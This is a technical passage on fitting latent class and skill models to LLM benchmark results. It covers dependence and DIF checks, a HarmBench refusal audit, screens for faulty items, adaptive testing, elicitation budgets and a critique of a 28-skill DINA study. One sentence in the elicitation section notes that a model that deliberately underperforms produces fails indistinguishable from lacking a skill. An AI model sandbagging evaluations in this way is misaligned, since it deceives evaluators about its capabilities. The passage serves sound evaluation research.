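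Larger studies have tested for dependence directly, and at first they appear to disagree. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard with six arrangements of continuous factors, and some pairs of items remained associated under every one. Grouping the items by benchmark explained only part of this, so an evaluator can't remove the dependence just by analyzing each benchmark separately. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) concludes that independence holds reasonably well, based on Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals after accounting for ability. The average Q3 was 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and 0.002 on GSM8K. Q3 exceeded 0.20 for about 1% of pairs on HellaSwag and ARC, and for 0.2% on GSM8K.

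The two findings are compatible. An average near zero is weak evidence of independence, because the ability estimates come from the same items, which makes the residuals roughly cancel. And 1% of pairs is enough to matter for a class analysis. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, that is about 5,000 pairs, or ten partners per item on average. If those pairs form clusters, as they would if items shared templates, a few clusters are enough to create false classes, even though they hardly affect an overall score.

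### Checks for dependence

For each pair of items, the basic check compares the observed share of models that pass both with the share that the fitted classes predict, $\sum_c \pi_c\, p_{ci}\, p_{cj}$. In the four-item example, a one-class fit predicts that 25% of models pass both items 1 and 2, but 45% do. With 134 models the standard error is about 4 points, so the 20-point gap is far larger than sampling error would explain.

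A threshold is harder to set when there are many pairs. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the check to the criteria in grading rubrics, simulates data that satisfy independence and runs them through the whole analysis. It flags a pair if its residual correlation exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones. This threshold flags about 5% of independent pairs, which would be about 6,200 pairs for 500 items. An evaluator who wants few false alarms can record the largest residual correlation in each simulated data set and use the 95th percentile of those as the threshold.

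This check can miss dependence between items when the model has fitted a false class to account for it. In the four-item example, the false two-class solution predicts the results on every pair of items exactly, so its residuals are zero. The evaluator should therefore inspect the residuals from a model with one class fewer than reported, and list the items on which each pair of classes differs. If those items come mostly from one template, passage or answer category, the split between those two classes is suspect.

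The evaluator can merge the suspected items into one joint item. In the example, merging items 1 and 2 gives an item with four outcomes, and a single class then fits perfectly with five parameters, whereas the false solution uses nine. The evaluator can also keep one randomly chosen item from each template and refit the classes, repeating this with other choices. A capability class should reappear with about the same members. Because having fewer items also makes the estimates less precise, the evaluator should compare these results with those from removing the same number of items at random. A class depended on the duplicates if it disappears when they are removed but remains after the random removals.

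The best way to check for effects of answer format is to score the responses in another way. Luo and colleagues gave 18 models the same labeled questions and scored the answers twice, once by the most probable option label and once by the most probable option text. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when scored by label.

They also tried a statistical correction on the BIG-Bench Hard results, giving each model its own adjustment for each correct answer. The clustering of "Yes" and "No" items fell from 0.96 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete clustering. When they left the adjustments out of the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 items moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. But when they applied a similar correction to the 18 models, the ranking moved further from the one based on option text without labels. Such a correction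 is useful for finding a format effect, but it can't replace better scoring.

### Latent class models that allow dependence

The simplest way to remove dependence between items is to add classes until it disappears, which always works eventually but produces the false classes the evaluator wants to avoid. Bowers and Culpepper's model instead merges dependent items automatically by dividing the items into groups called domains. Items within a domain may depend on one another in any way, while different domains are independent within each class. The fitting algorithm proposes moving items between domains, and a prior favors arrangements with little dependence. In the exam example, merging the two linked questions reduces the model from six classes and 47 parameters to three classes and 26 parameters.

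The number of classes falls similarly in real data. For 533 children whose parents reported coughs, wheezing and two skin conditions over two years, the best ordinary model had eight classes. The best domain model, which paired related symptoms from the same visit, had four and fitted better. In an educational data set and a survey of high-school students, the number of classes fell from seven to three.

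Flexibility makes identification harder. Bowers and Culpepper prove generic identifiability when the items can be divided into three sets that are independent of one another in every class and satisfy

$$\min(\kappa_1,r)+\min(\kappa_2,r)+\min(\kappa_3,r)\ \ge\ 2r+2,$$

where $\kappa_k$ is the number of possible response patterns on set k. This is Kruskal's condition again, except that dependent items must stay in the same set. Every arrangement of domains that the algorithm may choose has to satisfy it.

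With three classes and five independent items, dividing the items into two pairs and a single item gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is enough. If three of the items share a passage, the only possible division is that triple and two single items, which gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and is not enough. Adding a sixth item, independent of the others, restores the guarantee.

A large benchmark with many templates will easily satisfy the inequality, but it may require too many parameters. Five pass-fail items from one template, modeled jointly, have 31 free probabilities per class instead of five. For 500 items in 100 such templates, the total is 3,100 per class, far too many to estimate from 134 models. The evaluator can instead record only how many of the five variants each model passed. This reduces the number to five per template and loses little information if the variants are interchangeable.

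If one grader or answer format affects every item, all the items may belong to a single domain. If so, they can't be divided into three independent sets, and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many items there are. The evaluator has to fix the grader or describe its effect with a more specific model. Zhang and Martinez used a more specific model for repeated ratings, and its one correlation parameter raised the required number of ratings from three to five.

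A good fit also doesn't show which description is right. The six-class and three-class descriptions of the exam give exactly the same probabilities, so choosing three classes relies on a preference for simplicity and on knowing that the questions are linked.

### Items that work differently for different groups

Models in the same class may also differ systematically in their chances of passing an item. Suppose half of a class comes from one developer and passes each of two items independently with probability 0.9, while the other half passes each with probability 0.5. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), which means that equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of passing the same item. If the analyst ignores the developer, the two items have a covariance of 0.04 within the class. DIF on several items therefore also breaks conditional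 independence, and it can produce an extra class that reflects the developer rather than capability.

A difference in average scores is not DIF. The Mantel-Haenszel test therefore sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. For band k, let $P_{1k}$ and $F_{1k}$ be the numbers of models in the first group that pass and fail the item, $P_{2k}$ and $F_{2k}$ the same for the second group, and $n_k$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

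$$\frac{\sum_k P_{1k}F_{2k}/n_k}{\sum_k F_{1k}P_{2k}/n_k}.$$

Suppose that in the upper band, 8 of 10 models from developer A and 4 of 5 from developer B pass the item, and that in the lower band, 1 of 5 from A and 2 of 10 from B pass it. Overall, 60% of A's models pass, compared with 40% of B's. But within each band the two developers' pass rates are equal, so the odds ratio is 1.

The groups can also be versions of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English originals. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of math problems, and 31.8% of MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty after adjusting for overall level. So an evaluator can't assume that pass probabilities estimated in English still hold for a translated benchmark.

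### The HarmBench audit

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behavior. They used the results of 81 models on 398 items from the HELM Safety leaderboard. Two language models had judged each response on a five-point scale, and they counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top score. The average pass rate was 67%. Three other refusal data sets on the leaderboard had pass rates above 90%, too high for a useful item analysis.

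HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues asked whether one tendency to refuse could explain the results on all three types. They hid 20% of the responses, fitted several continuous-ability models to the rest and measured log-loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, where lower is better).

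| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One ability, 2PL with a guessing rate for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, no assigned meaning | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per subject area | 0.255 |

The first row makes a single ability look worse than it is. The simpler Rasch model reached 0.330, and since it is a special case of the 2PL, the 2PL's poor result probably comes from how it was estimated. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 77% for the actual result. The three-ability model predicted better in all five random splits. Copyright items account for much of the difference, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that results on them depend mostly on what a model has memorized. But without those items, two abilities still predicted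 better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

To check for differential item functioning (DIF), they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using three ability bands. They simulated 5,000 data sets with no group differences, took the largest statistic from each, and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of those values. With models matched on a single refusal score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items and a logistic regression test flagged 17. With models matched separately on each type of request, the tests flagged 1 and 2. A comparison of closed and open-weight models flagged no items, although their average scores were 0.776 and 0.507.

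Most of the apparent differences between developers could therefore come from combining separate behaviors into one score. If one developer's models are relatively better at refusing copyright requests, matching on the total score makes individual copyright items look biased. But the lack of flags after finer matching is weak evidence that the developers' models behave alike. Eleven models in three bands leave an average of fewer than four per band, so the test would detect only large differences. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the finer ability scores include the items being tested and can hide real differences. Models from the same developer are also not independent, which may have inflated the original count of 13 flags.

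The audit did not fit latent classes, so it does not establish whether distinct refusal profiles exist. It shows that an evaluator should look for them within each type of request as well as across all 398 items.

### Detecting faulty items

An item can also be faulty for every model, for example because its answer key is wrong. Researchers have recently developed several methods for finding such items from pass-fail results. Truong and colleagues assume that all the items depend on one ability, in which case no two items can have a negative correlation. They flag items with unusually low average correlations and ask experts to review them. On nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed defects in up to 84% of the 50 flagged items. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organizations.

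Removing items because of low correlations could remove the evidence for classes. Two classes with opposite strengths produce negative correlations between good items. If two classes of equal size pass one item with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 and another with 0.2 and 0.9, the covariance of the two items is −0.12. Near copies of an item correlate highly with each other, so they can look like excellent items.

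Land and Bikel look for items that stronger models are more likely to fail. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they fit two curves to each item's pass rate, one that approaches 100% as ability grows and one that approaches zero. An item is suspect if the second curve fits better. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% had wrong labels, according to a language model that weighed the judgments of several strong models. This figure may be too high, because the method and the check both rely on strong models disagreeing with the answer key. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because it had trained on the benchmark's data.

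An item with a wrong answer key can still separate classes, so the error need not affect identifiability. But a pass on that item then means the model gave a wrong answer, so a class that does well on such items may consist of weaker models or of models that learned the wrong answers.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, rank six models by overall performance, collect 20 answers per item from each, and flag an item if its pass rate drops from a weaker model to a stronger one by more than chance would explain. Depending on which six models they used, they flagged 48% to 58% of items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 4% to 8% in the MATH benchmark, and 4% to 28% in GSM8K. The wide range on GSM8K means that many flags reflect the choice of models, and Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof of a defect.

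None of these screens replaces a test for DIF. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), for example, explicitly does not address group differences. An evaluator should read the flagged items before removing any, correct answer keys and graders where possible, then refit the classes. If a class disappears after a few corrections, the evaluator should not report it as a capability.

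## Placing one model in a class, and what its fails leave unknown

Suppose the classes have passed these checks, and an evaluator who knows their proportions and pass probabilities exactly wants to use a new model's test results to assign it to a class. With enough suitable items, the chance of a wrong assignment is small and easy to calculate. But the calculation covers only skills that some item requires and classes that the evaluator already knows. It also can't show whether the model failed an item for lack of skill or because of how the evaluator ran it.

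### The weight of one pass or fail

For two classes A and B, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. After a response pattern x, the odds that the model belongs to A rather than B are

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\,\prod_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{p_{Aj}}{p_{Bj}}\right)^{x_j}\left(\frac{1-p_{Aj}}{1-p_{Bj}}\right)^{1-x_j}.$$

The first fraction is the prior odds, which come from the class proportions. Each item's result multiplies the odds by a factor whose logarithm is the item's weight of evidence. If members of A pass an item with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds by 4 and a fail divides them by 4.

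A pass and a fail on the same item can carry different weight. Suppose members of A pass a hard item 30% of the time and members of B pass it 1% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model belongs to A rather than B by 30, but a fail multiplies them by 0.7/0.99, or 0.71, so it takes ten fails to offset one pass. Passing such items can establish that a model has a capability, but failing them is weak evidence that it lacks one. To rule a capability out, an evaluator needs items that capable models almost always pass.

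The prior odds matter most when a class is rare. If models in class A pass each item with probability 0.8 and models in class B with probability 0.2, and the classes are equal in size, a model that passes three out of three items has odds of 64 to 1 of belonging to A. If only 2% of models belong to A, the odds fall to 64 to 49, a probability of about 57%. Class proportions estimated from a leaderboard may not apply to a new frontier model, so the evaluator should check how the result changes under other priors.

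### Error rates for one skill and for many

Suppose half of all models have a certain skill, and each item requires only that skill, with slip and guess rates of 0.2. The evaluator credits a model with the skill if it passes more than half of the items. With three items, a model that has the skill fails two or more with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2³ = 0.104, and a model that lacks it passes two or more with the same probability. The error rate is therefore about 10%. A fourth item doesn't lower it, because the evaluator then has to break ties at random.

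That 10% is an average over two very different groups. About half of models (52%) pass all three items or none, and the assignment is wrong for one in 65 of them. The rest pass one or two items, and the assignment is wrong for one in five of them. The evaluator should therefore report the probability for the particular model as well as the test's average error.

A profile that contains more skills is more likely to have at least one wrong. If each of the K skills has its own items and the same chance of being classified correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole profile is right is the chance for one skill raised to the power K.

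| Items per skill | Error for one skill | All of 10 skills right | All of 28 skills right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 33% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 55% | 19% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 89% | 72% |
| 19 | 0.16% | 98% | 96% |

With three items per skill, a 28-skill profile contains about three mistakes on average. Getting the whole profile right 95% of the time takes 19 items per skill, or 532 in total. A probability for each skill is easier to defend than a single most likely profile. Liu and colleagues calculate both for language models and base their comparisons on the probabilities.

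An item that requires several skills provides less evidence about each skill. Suppose half of all models can do algebra, half can code, and the two skills are independent. If a model fails an item that requires only algebra, the probability that it can do algebra drops from 50% to 20%. If the item requires both skills, a fail lowers that probability to 38%, because the missing skill may be coding.

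The assumed list of skills also affects which skill a failure counts against. Jo and Wilson analyzed the same answers under two skill structures. In the first, poor results on a movie recommendation task could lower only a model's estimated social reasoning. The second also required world knowledge for that task, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

### Shorter tests through adaptive item choice

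An evaluator can use fewer items by stopping as soon as the result is clear. With the same 0.8 and 0.2 items, suppose the test ends when the numbers of passes and fails differ by two. The odds are then 16 to 1, so the error rate is 5.9%, about the same as for a fixed test of five items, but the test takes only 2.9 items on average. Waiting for a difference of three lowers the error rate to 1.5% and takes 4.8 items on average, whereas a fixed test of nine items has an error rate of 2.0%.

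When items differ, the evaluator can also choose the next one based on the answers so far. For classes, a good choice is the item whose pass probability differs most across the classes that remain plausible. For the 2PL model of continuous ability, the usual criterion is the Fisher information, $a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$, which favors items that discriminate sharply and that the model being tested has about an even chance of passing.

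Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested this method on six benchmarks in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a 2PL model to the results of 102 language models on each benchmark, then used it to choose items for checkpoints from six other models. They evaluated the method by comparing each checkpoint's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten items, the average difference in rank was 20.0 using the percentage correct on random items, 14.1 using an ability estimate from random items and 10.1 using an ability estimate from adaptively chosen items. The estimate from 50 adaptive items (8.8) did slightly better than the percentage correct on 500 random items (9.1). With 500 items, adaptive choice hardly improved on the ability estimate from random items (8.3 against 8.4).

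Choosing items adaptively also avoided mislabeled MMLU questions, which averaged 0.01 in a 100-item adaptive test and 0.75 in a random one. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once it reached a set precision, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

These results are about positions on a single scale, and estimating a skill profile takes more answers. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 3,048 language models to train a neural skill model with 100 skills, then tested it on 200 other language models. With 20 adaptively chosen answers, it predicted benchmark scores with an average error of 6.1 percentage points, the same as with 100 random answers. The error was 9.5 points with no answers and 4.2 points with all 7,618. But after 20 adaptive answers, the skill estimates had an average correlation of only 0.42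 with those based on every answer, rising to only 0.66 after 500. A short adaptive test can therefore estimate a model's overall level well while leaving its skill profile largely uncertain.

### Skills that no item requires

If having a skill does not change the chance of passing any item, every likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the probability that a model has the skill stays at its prior value. Gu and Xu prove for the DINA model that this problem remains even if the evaluator knows all the slip and guess rates.

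Suppose every item requires algebra, and some also require code. An evaluator assumes that 30% of models have neither skill and 10% have only code. The probability that a model without algebra has code is then 25% before the test, and it stays 25% after any number of these items.

Software may still report a value for an untested skill. Arda and colleagues trained their skill model without two of its five benchmarks, which left 15 of the 100 skills with no training items. They used it to pick a language model for each question in one of the omitted benchmarks, the instruction-following test IFEval. The chosen models answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for a random choice and 73% for the single strongest model. The missing skills explain only part of this result, because only 23% of the IFEval questions involved any of them.

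The remedy is to add items that require the skill, and preferably no other skill. More items of the existing kinds may not help. In the same study, three benchmarks together covered 98 of the 100 skills, and the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard added only one more. Evaluators have to think of a skill before they can add items for it, so a capability that nobody has considered may go untested.

### Items that all models pass or all models fail

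An item also provides little evidence if both classes almost always pass it. With pass probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, a hundred passes in a row multiply the odds by less than 8, while two passes on the items with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 multiply them by 16. A fail would be stronger evidence than a pass, but on such an easy item it may come from a wrong answer key.

Many benchmarks are now in this position for the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. That number depends on a generous allowance for noise, because the paper's formula treats a benchmark of n items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so 500 items count as about 22. Using n would have kept the benchmarks in a similar order,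 but only 18% would have stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

A benchmark's usefulness depends on which models the evaluator wants to distinguish. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the five best models on SWE-bench were within 1.3 percentage points of one another in spring 2026, but their scores on GPQA spanned 9.1 points. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. An evaluator should look up current scores before placing a frontier model in a class, because a benchmark that separated the leading models a few months ago may no longer do so.

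Items that no model passes are uninformative for the opposite reason. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than any in the calibration group would quickly reach these items, and the method could not tell which are harder. In a latent class model, the estimated probability of passing such an item may be exactly zero in every class. If a new model passes one, the new model's response pattern has zero probability in every class, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

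Harder items would help with saturation, and newer models' results would help with items that no model has passed. Without harder items, transcripts of correct solutions can provide some of the missing information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge model compared pairs of transcripts from items that the three best earlier models had all solved. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder items. The mean squared error on the ability scale was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when they assigned every newer model the earlier models' average ability. This baseline is weak because newer models are usually stronger. The improvement was statistically clear for coding and cybersecurity but not for science or mathematics.

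### Models outside the known classes

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the known classes, so their probabilities always sum to 1, even if the model belongs to none of them. Suppose that members of one class pass each item with probability 0.8 and members of the other with probability 0.2. A new model passes all 11 algebra items and fails all 9 code items. Passes outnumber fails by two, so with equal priors the new model belongs to the stronger class with probability 94%. Yet a member of that class would produce these scores only about once in 23 million tests.

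The evaluator should therefore also check whether the pattern is plausible for the assigned class, by simulating many members of that class and comparing their scores with the new model's. The total score isn't enough, because about 1% of the stronger class would pass 11 or fewer of the 20 items, which is unusual but not alarming. The mismatch becomes obvious only when the evaluator scores algebra and code separately.

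Such errors can be large, as they were when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* calibrated its transcript method for mathematics on models from late 2024, then applied it to new ones in early 2025. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three models without extended reasoning and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The method underestimated all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability, and removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only roughly halved the error. Although the method estimates a continuous ability, a latent class model calibrated on older models carries the same risk.

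The best remedy is to add several recent models of the new kind to the calibration group and refit the classes. One unusual model can't establish a class. Even if a model fits an old class perfectly, it may belong to a new one, because it may differ only in skills that no item requires.

### What the classes are called

The names of the classes come from an analyst, not from identifiability theory. The analyst chooses them after looking at the items, or before the analysis through the tags in a Q-matrix.

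Arda and colleagues automated this step. A language model listed the skills that each of 9,523 items required, and an algorithm grouped the resulting 13,276 different phrases into 100 skills by similarity of meaning. Three engineers then judged 780 pairings of a skill with a question and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote. This supports the tags, but the engineers did not check whether other necessary skills were missing. The tags also depended on the language model's input. Two runs that used only the question had an overlap of 0.73 in the words of their labels. Adding the reference solution reduced the overlap to 0.37.

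The skill estimates were stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between training runs. But every run used the same Q-matrix, so this stability is not evidence that the skills are named correctly. A better test is whether the estimate for a skill predicts accuracy on new items with the same tag. That correlation averaged 0.35 after accounting for a language model's overall accuracy, 0.14 after accounting for its accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and 0.02 after accounting for its accuracy on each of 38 subtasks. The estimates therefore added almost nothing to a list of the subtasks on which each language model did well.

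To check whether a class's name fits, the evaluator can write new items that require the named skill but differ from the old ones in format, topic and source. Models in a class labeled "good at algebra" should do well on all of them. The evaluator should also include items that resemble the old ones but don't require algebra. If the class has the same advantage over other classes on those items, it needs a different name.

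### Fails that depend on how the model was run

A model may have a skill and still fail because of the prompt, the tools or the budget. Let e be the chance that the test conditions bring out a skill that the model has, and s the chance that it slips even then. Ignoring guesses, the pass probability is

$$e\,(1-s).$$

A pass probability of 0.45 could come from e = 0.5 and s = 0.1, or from e = 0.9 and s = 0.5. In the first case, better test conditions could double the pass rate, and in the second they would raise it only slightly. The DINA model's slip rate is $1-e(1-s)$ either way, so results under one set of conditions cannot distinguish the two cases.

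The problem is worse if the test conditions suppress a skill on every item at once, for example because a tool is missing. Eleven fails on the 0.8 and 0.2 items give odds of about four million to one against the skill only if the fails are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the conditions hide the skill completely, so that a model with the skill performs like one without it. Any string of fails is then at least 5% as probable for a model with the skill as for one without. With equal prior odds, the probability that the model has the skill can't fall below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, however many items it fails.

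Recent studies suggest that elicitation, meaning how well the test conditions bring out a model's skills, can greatly affect scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models far larger token budgets than usual and allowed repeated submissions. A token budget limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may process.

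| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small budget may understate their progress.

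Repeated submissions also raised scores, by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 6.4 on FrontierMath. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. This gives a model without the skill more chances to guess correctly, so some of the gain may be a higher guess rate rather than better elicitation.

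The number of items a model fails also depends on the prompt and scaffold. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt that asked GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its score on 1,317 problems from 94.0% to 96.4%, reducing the number of fails from 79 to 48. A more restrictive prompt that had worked better on GPT-4o scored 2.4 points lower on GPT-5, so the best prompt for one model may not be the best for the next. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a much larger difference for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified under light elicitation and 62.2% under strong elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR showing that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some agentic tasks.

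A better scaffold may work partly by making the agent do more computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds with higher average scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also had higher average costs. Evaluators should therefore also compare scaffolds at equal budgets.

A model that deliberately underperforms can also produce fails that pass-fail results cannot distinguish from a lack of skill.

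More items under the same conditions won't resolve this uncertainty. The evaluator should instead vary the prompt, tools and scaffold, and raise the budget until the pass rate stops increasing. If the model then passes items that models without the skill almost never pass, that is strong evidence it has the skill. If it still fails, the evaluator should report the conditions and budgets tried along with the result, because stronger elicitation could still reveal the skill.

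## The checks applied to 2,765 language models on 903 mathematics problems

Liu and colleagues fitted a DINA model with 28 skills to the results of 2,765 language models, and all of these checks apply to their study. The benchmark has far more items than identification requires, and the skill tags have a suitable structure before the fitting algorithm revises them. But the consistency theorem behind the method requires many more models than exist, and the researchers don't test whether 28 skills predict results better than a single ability.

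### From problem texts to 28 skills

The items are Level 5 problems, the hardest in the MATH benchmark, and the results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The original table had 4,491 models and 1,324 items. Liu and colleagues removed every model and every item with an average pass rate below 5%, or 38% of the models and 32% of the items, which left 2,765 models and 903 items.

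To find the skills, Liu and colleagues ran each item and its solution through an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped similar items into clusters, with a penalty that discouraged mixing the benchmark's seven official topics. They kept 28 clusters of at least ten items each and treated each cluster as one attribute. Google's Gemini 3 Pro summarized the skills each cluster required, and the researchers checked each summary against the cluster's most distinctive words.

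Each item in the resulting reference Q-matrix has exactly one attribute. Some attributes look like near duplicates, such as "complex numbers and roots" and "nonlinear root and complex numbers". This may be because the penalty kept similar items apart if they came from different topics.

Texts can be similar without requiring the same skill, so Liu and colleagues let the results revise the tags. Each entry of the final Q-matrix has a prior probability of 0.9 of agreeing with the reference. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

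1. For each model and attribute, it compares how well the model's results fit with and without that attribute, and draws a 1 or a 0 at the resulting odds.
2. It does the same for each entry of the Q-matrix, adding the prior to the odds.
3. It updates running totals of how often models with and without the required attributes pass each item, giving new draws less weight as the rounds go on.
4. It sets each item's two pass probabilities to the pass rates in those totals.

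The algorithm changes one entry at a time, so it never has to list all the profiles. It took under seven minutes on average to run on a simulated data set with 3,000 models, 2,000 items and 30 attributes.

The prior probability of 0.9 is weaker than it looks, because it adds only ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of an entry. The fitted pass rates average 0.53 for models with all the required attributes and 0.15 for the others. If adding a tag moves a model that failed the item from the first group to the second, the log-likelihood rises by ln(0.85/0.47), or 0.59. Four such fails therefore outweigh the prior if no passes count against them. Each item has 2,765 results, so they can easily override the prior.

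### Item count and the reference tags

The benchmark's 903 problems are enough in number, since 34 well-chosen items can identify a DINA model with 28 attributes.

The reference Q-matrix also meets the three DINA conditions. Each attribute has at least ten items that require only that attribute, which satisfies the conditions that it have one such item and that at least three items require it. Removing one of these single-attribute items per attribute still leaves each column with at least nine 1s in rows where every other column has 0s, so no two columns are equal.

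Those conditions assume that every profile occurs in the population, which is impossible in practice with 28 attributes. With a Q-matrix this simple, however, that assumption is unnecessary. The items for one attribute depend on that attribute alone, so any three of them form the three-item, two-class case, which has a unique solution as long as some models have the attribute and others lack it. Once the analyst knows every item's pass probabilities, the joint results on one item per attribute determine the share of every profile. So with perfect data and correct reference tags, the model would be identifiable.

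### The revised tags

The final Q-matrix is harder to judge because Liu and colleagues print only 45 of its 903 rows. They chose these items to illustrate the attributes, so they are not a random sample. Fourteen of the 45 items still have a single attribute. The others have between two and seven, and the overall average is 2.3.

In the 45 printed rows, 12 of the 28 attributes have an item tagged with that attribute alone. The other 16 may have one among the 858 rows that the paper omits. If single-tag items are as common throughout the benchmark as in the printed rows, there are about 280 of them, probably enough to cover most attributes. But the revisions may have left some attributes without one. The attribute "solve equations" appears in 15 of the printed rows, always with at least one other attribute. If it never appears alone in any of the 903 items, the benchmark cannot distinguish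 models with only that skill from models with none of the 28.

Some of the revisions make sense. For an item that asks for the smallest distance from the origin to a parabola, the algorithm added "solve equations" to the original tag, "range of functions", and the solution does require solving an equation. Other revisions are hard to defend. The algorithm added "domains and integer counting" and "range of functions" to the item "solve 2 − 3iz = 3 + 2iz", and it added "game theory with integers" to an item about the sum of the odd integers from 500 to 700. Under the DINA model, a language model that lacks the game theory skill could answer the item about the sum correctly only by guessing. One item about a determinant ended up with seven required attributes.

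Liu and colleagues describe some of the added tags as noise, but still interpret the fitted matrix as a refinement of the original. An added tag can also reflect a model's overall strength. If strong models tend to have the "game theory" attribute and weak ones tend to lack it, adding the tag to any item that separates strong from weak models will improve the fit, even if the item doesn't involve game theory.

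The near-duplicate attributes also make it hard to tell which tag an item should have. If almost every model has both complex-number skills or neither, an item fits about equally well with either tag. Both printed items that started under "complex numbers and roots" lost that tag, and one gained "nonlinear root and complex numbers" instead.

### What the consistency theorem requires

Liu and colleagues rely on a theorem for the claim that their method recovers both the tags and the skill profiles as the data grow. Gu and Xu (2020), in *A Joint MLE Approach to Large-Scale Structured Latent Attribute Analysis*, proved it for the case where the numbers of respondents, items and attributes all increase together. The theorem covers estimation without a prior on the Q-matrix. It states that, in the limit, the share of items with wrong tags and the share of respondents with wrong profiles become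 negligible compared with

$$\frac{\gamma}{\Delta^2\,\pi_{\min}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\gamma}{\Delta^2\,q_{\min}},$$

respectively. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between an item's two pass probabilities, $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of respondents with the rarest profile, and $q_{\min}$ is the smallest share of items that any one attribute has to itself. The factor $\gamma$ is

$$\gamma = \frac{(\ln J)^{1+\epsilon}}{\sqrt{J}}\,\sqrt{M K \ln 2},$$

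where M is the average pass rate and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

The theorem requires every one of the $2^K$ profiles to occur among the tested respondents, in roughly balanced numbers. With 28 attributes there are 268 million profiles, and 2,765 models can cover at most 0.001% of them. The rarest profile therefore has a share of zero, so the theorem does not apply. A sample this size could meet the requirement for at most 11 attributes. Each further attribute would require twice as many models, so the number of models would have to grow exponentially with the number of skills. Liu and colleagues argue that the theory suits language models because the numbers of models and items grow faster than the number of skills, which is a weaker condition.

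The theorem assumes complete coverage for both conclusions, but missing profiles threaten the revised tags more directly than the models' profiles. The rarest profile's share appears only in the bound for the tags, while the bound for the profiles depends on how many items test each attribute alone. To find out whether an item requires algebra as well as geometry, an analyst has to compare models that have both skills with models that have only geometry. If every model that has geometry also has algebra, the data would look the same with or without the algebra tag.

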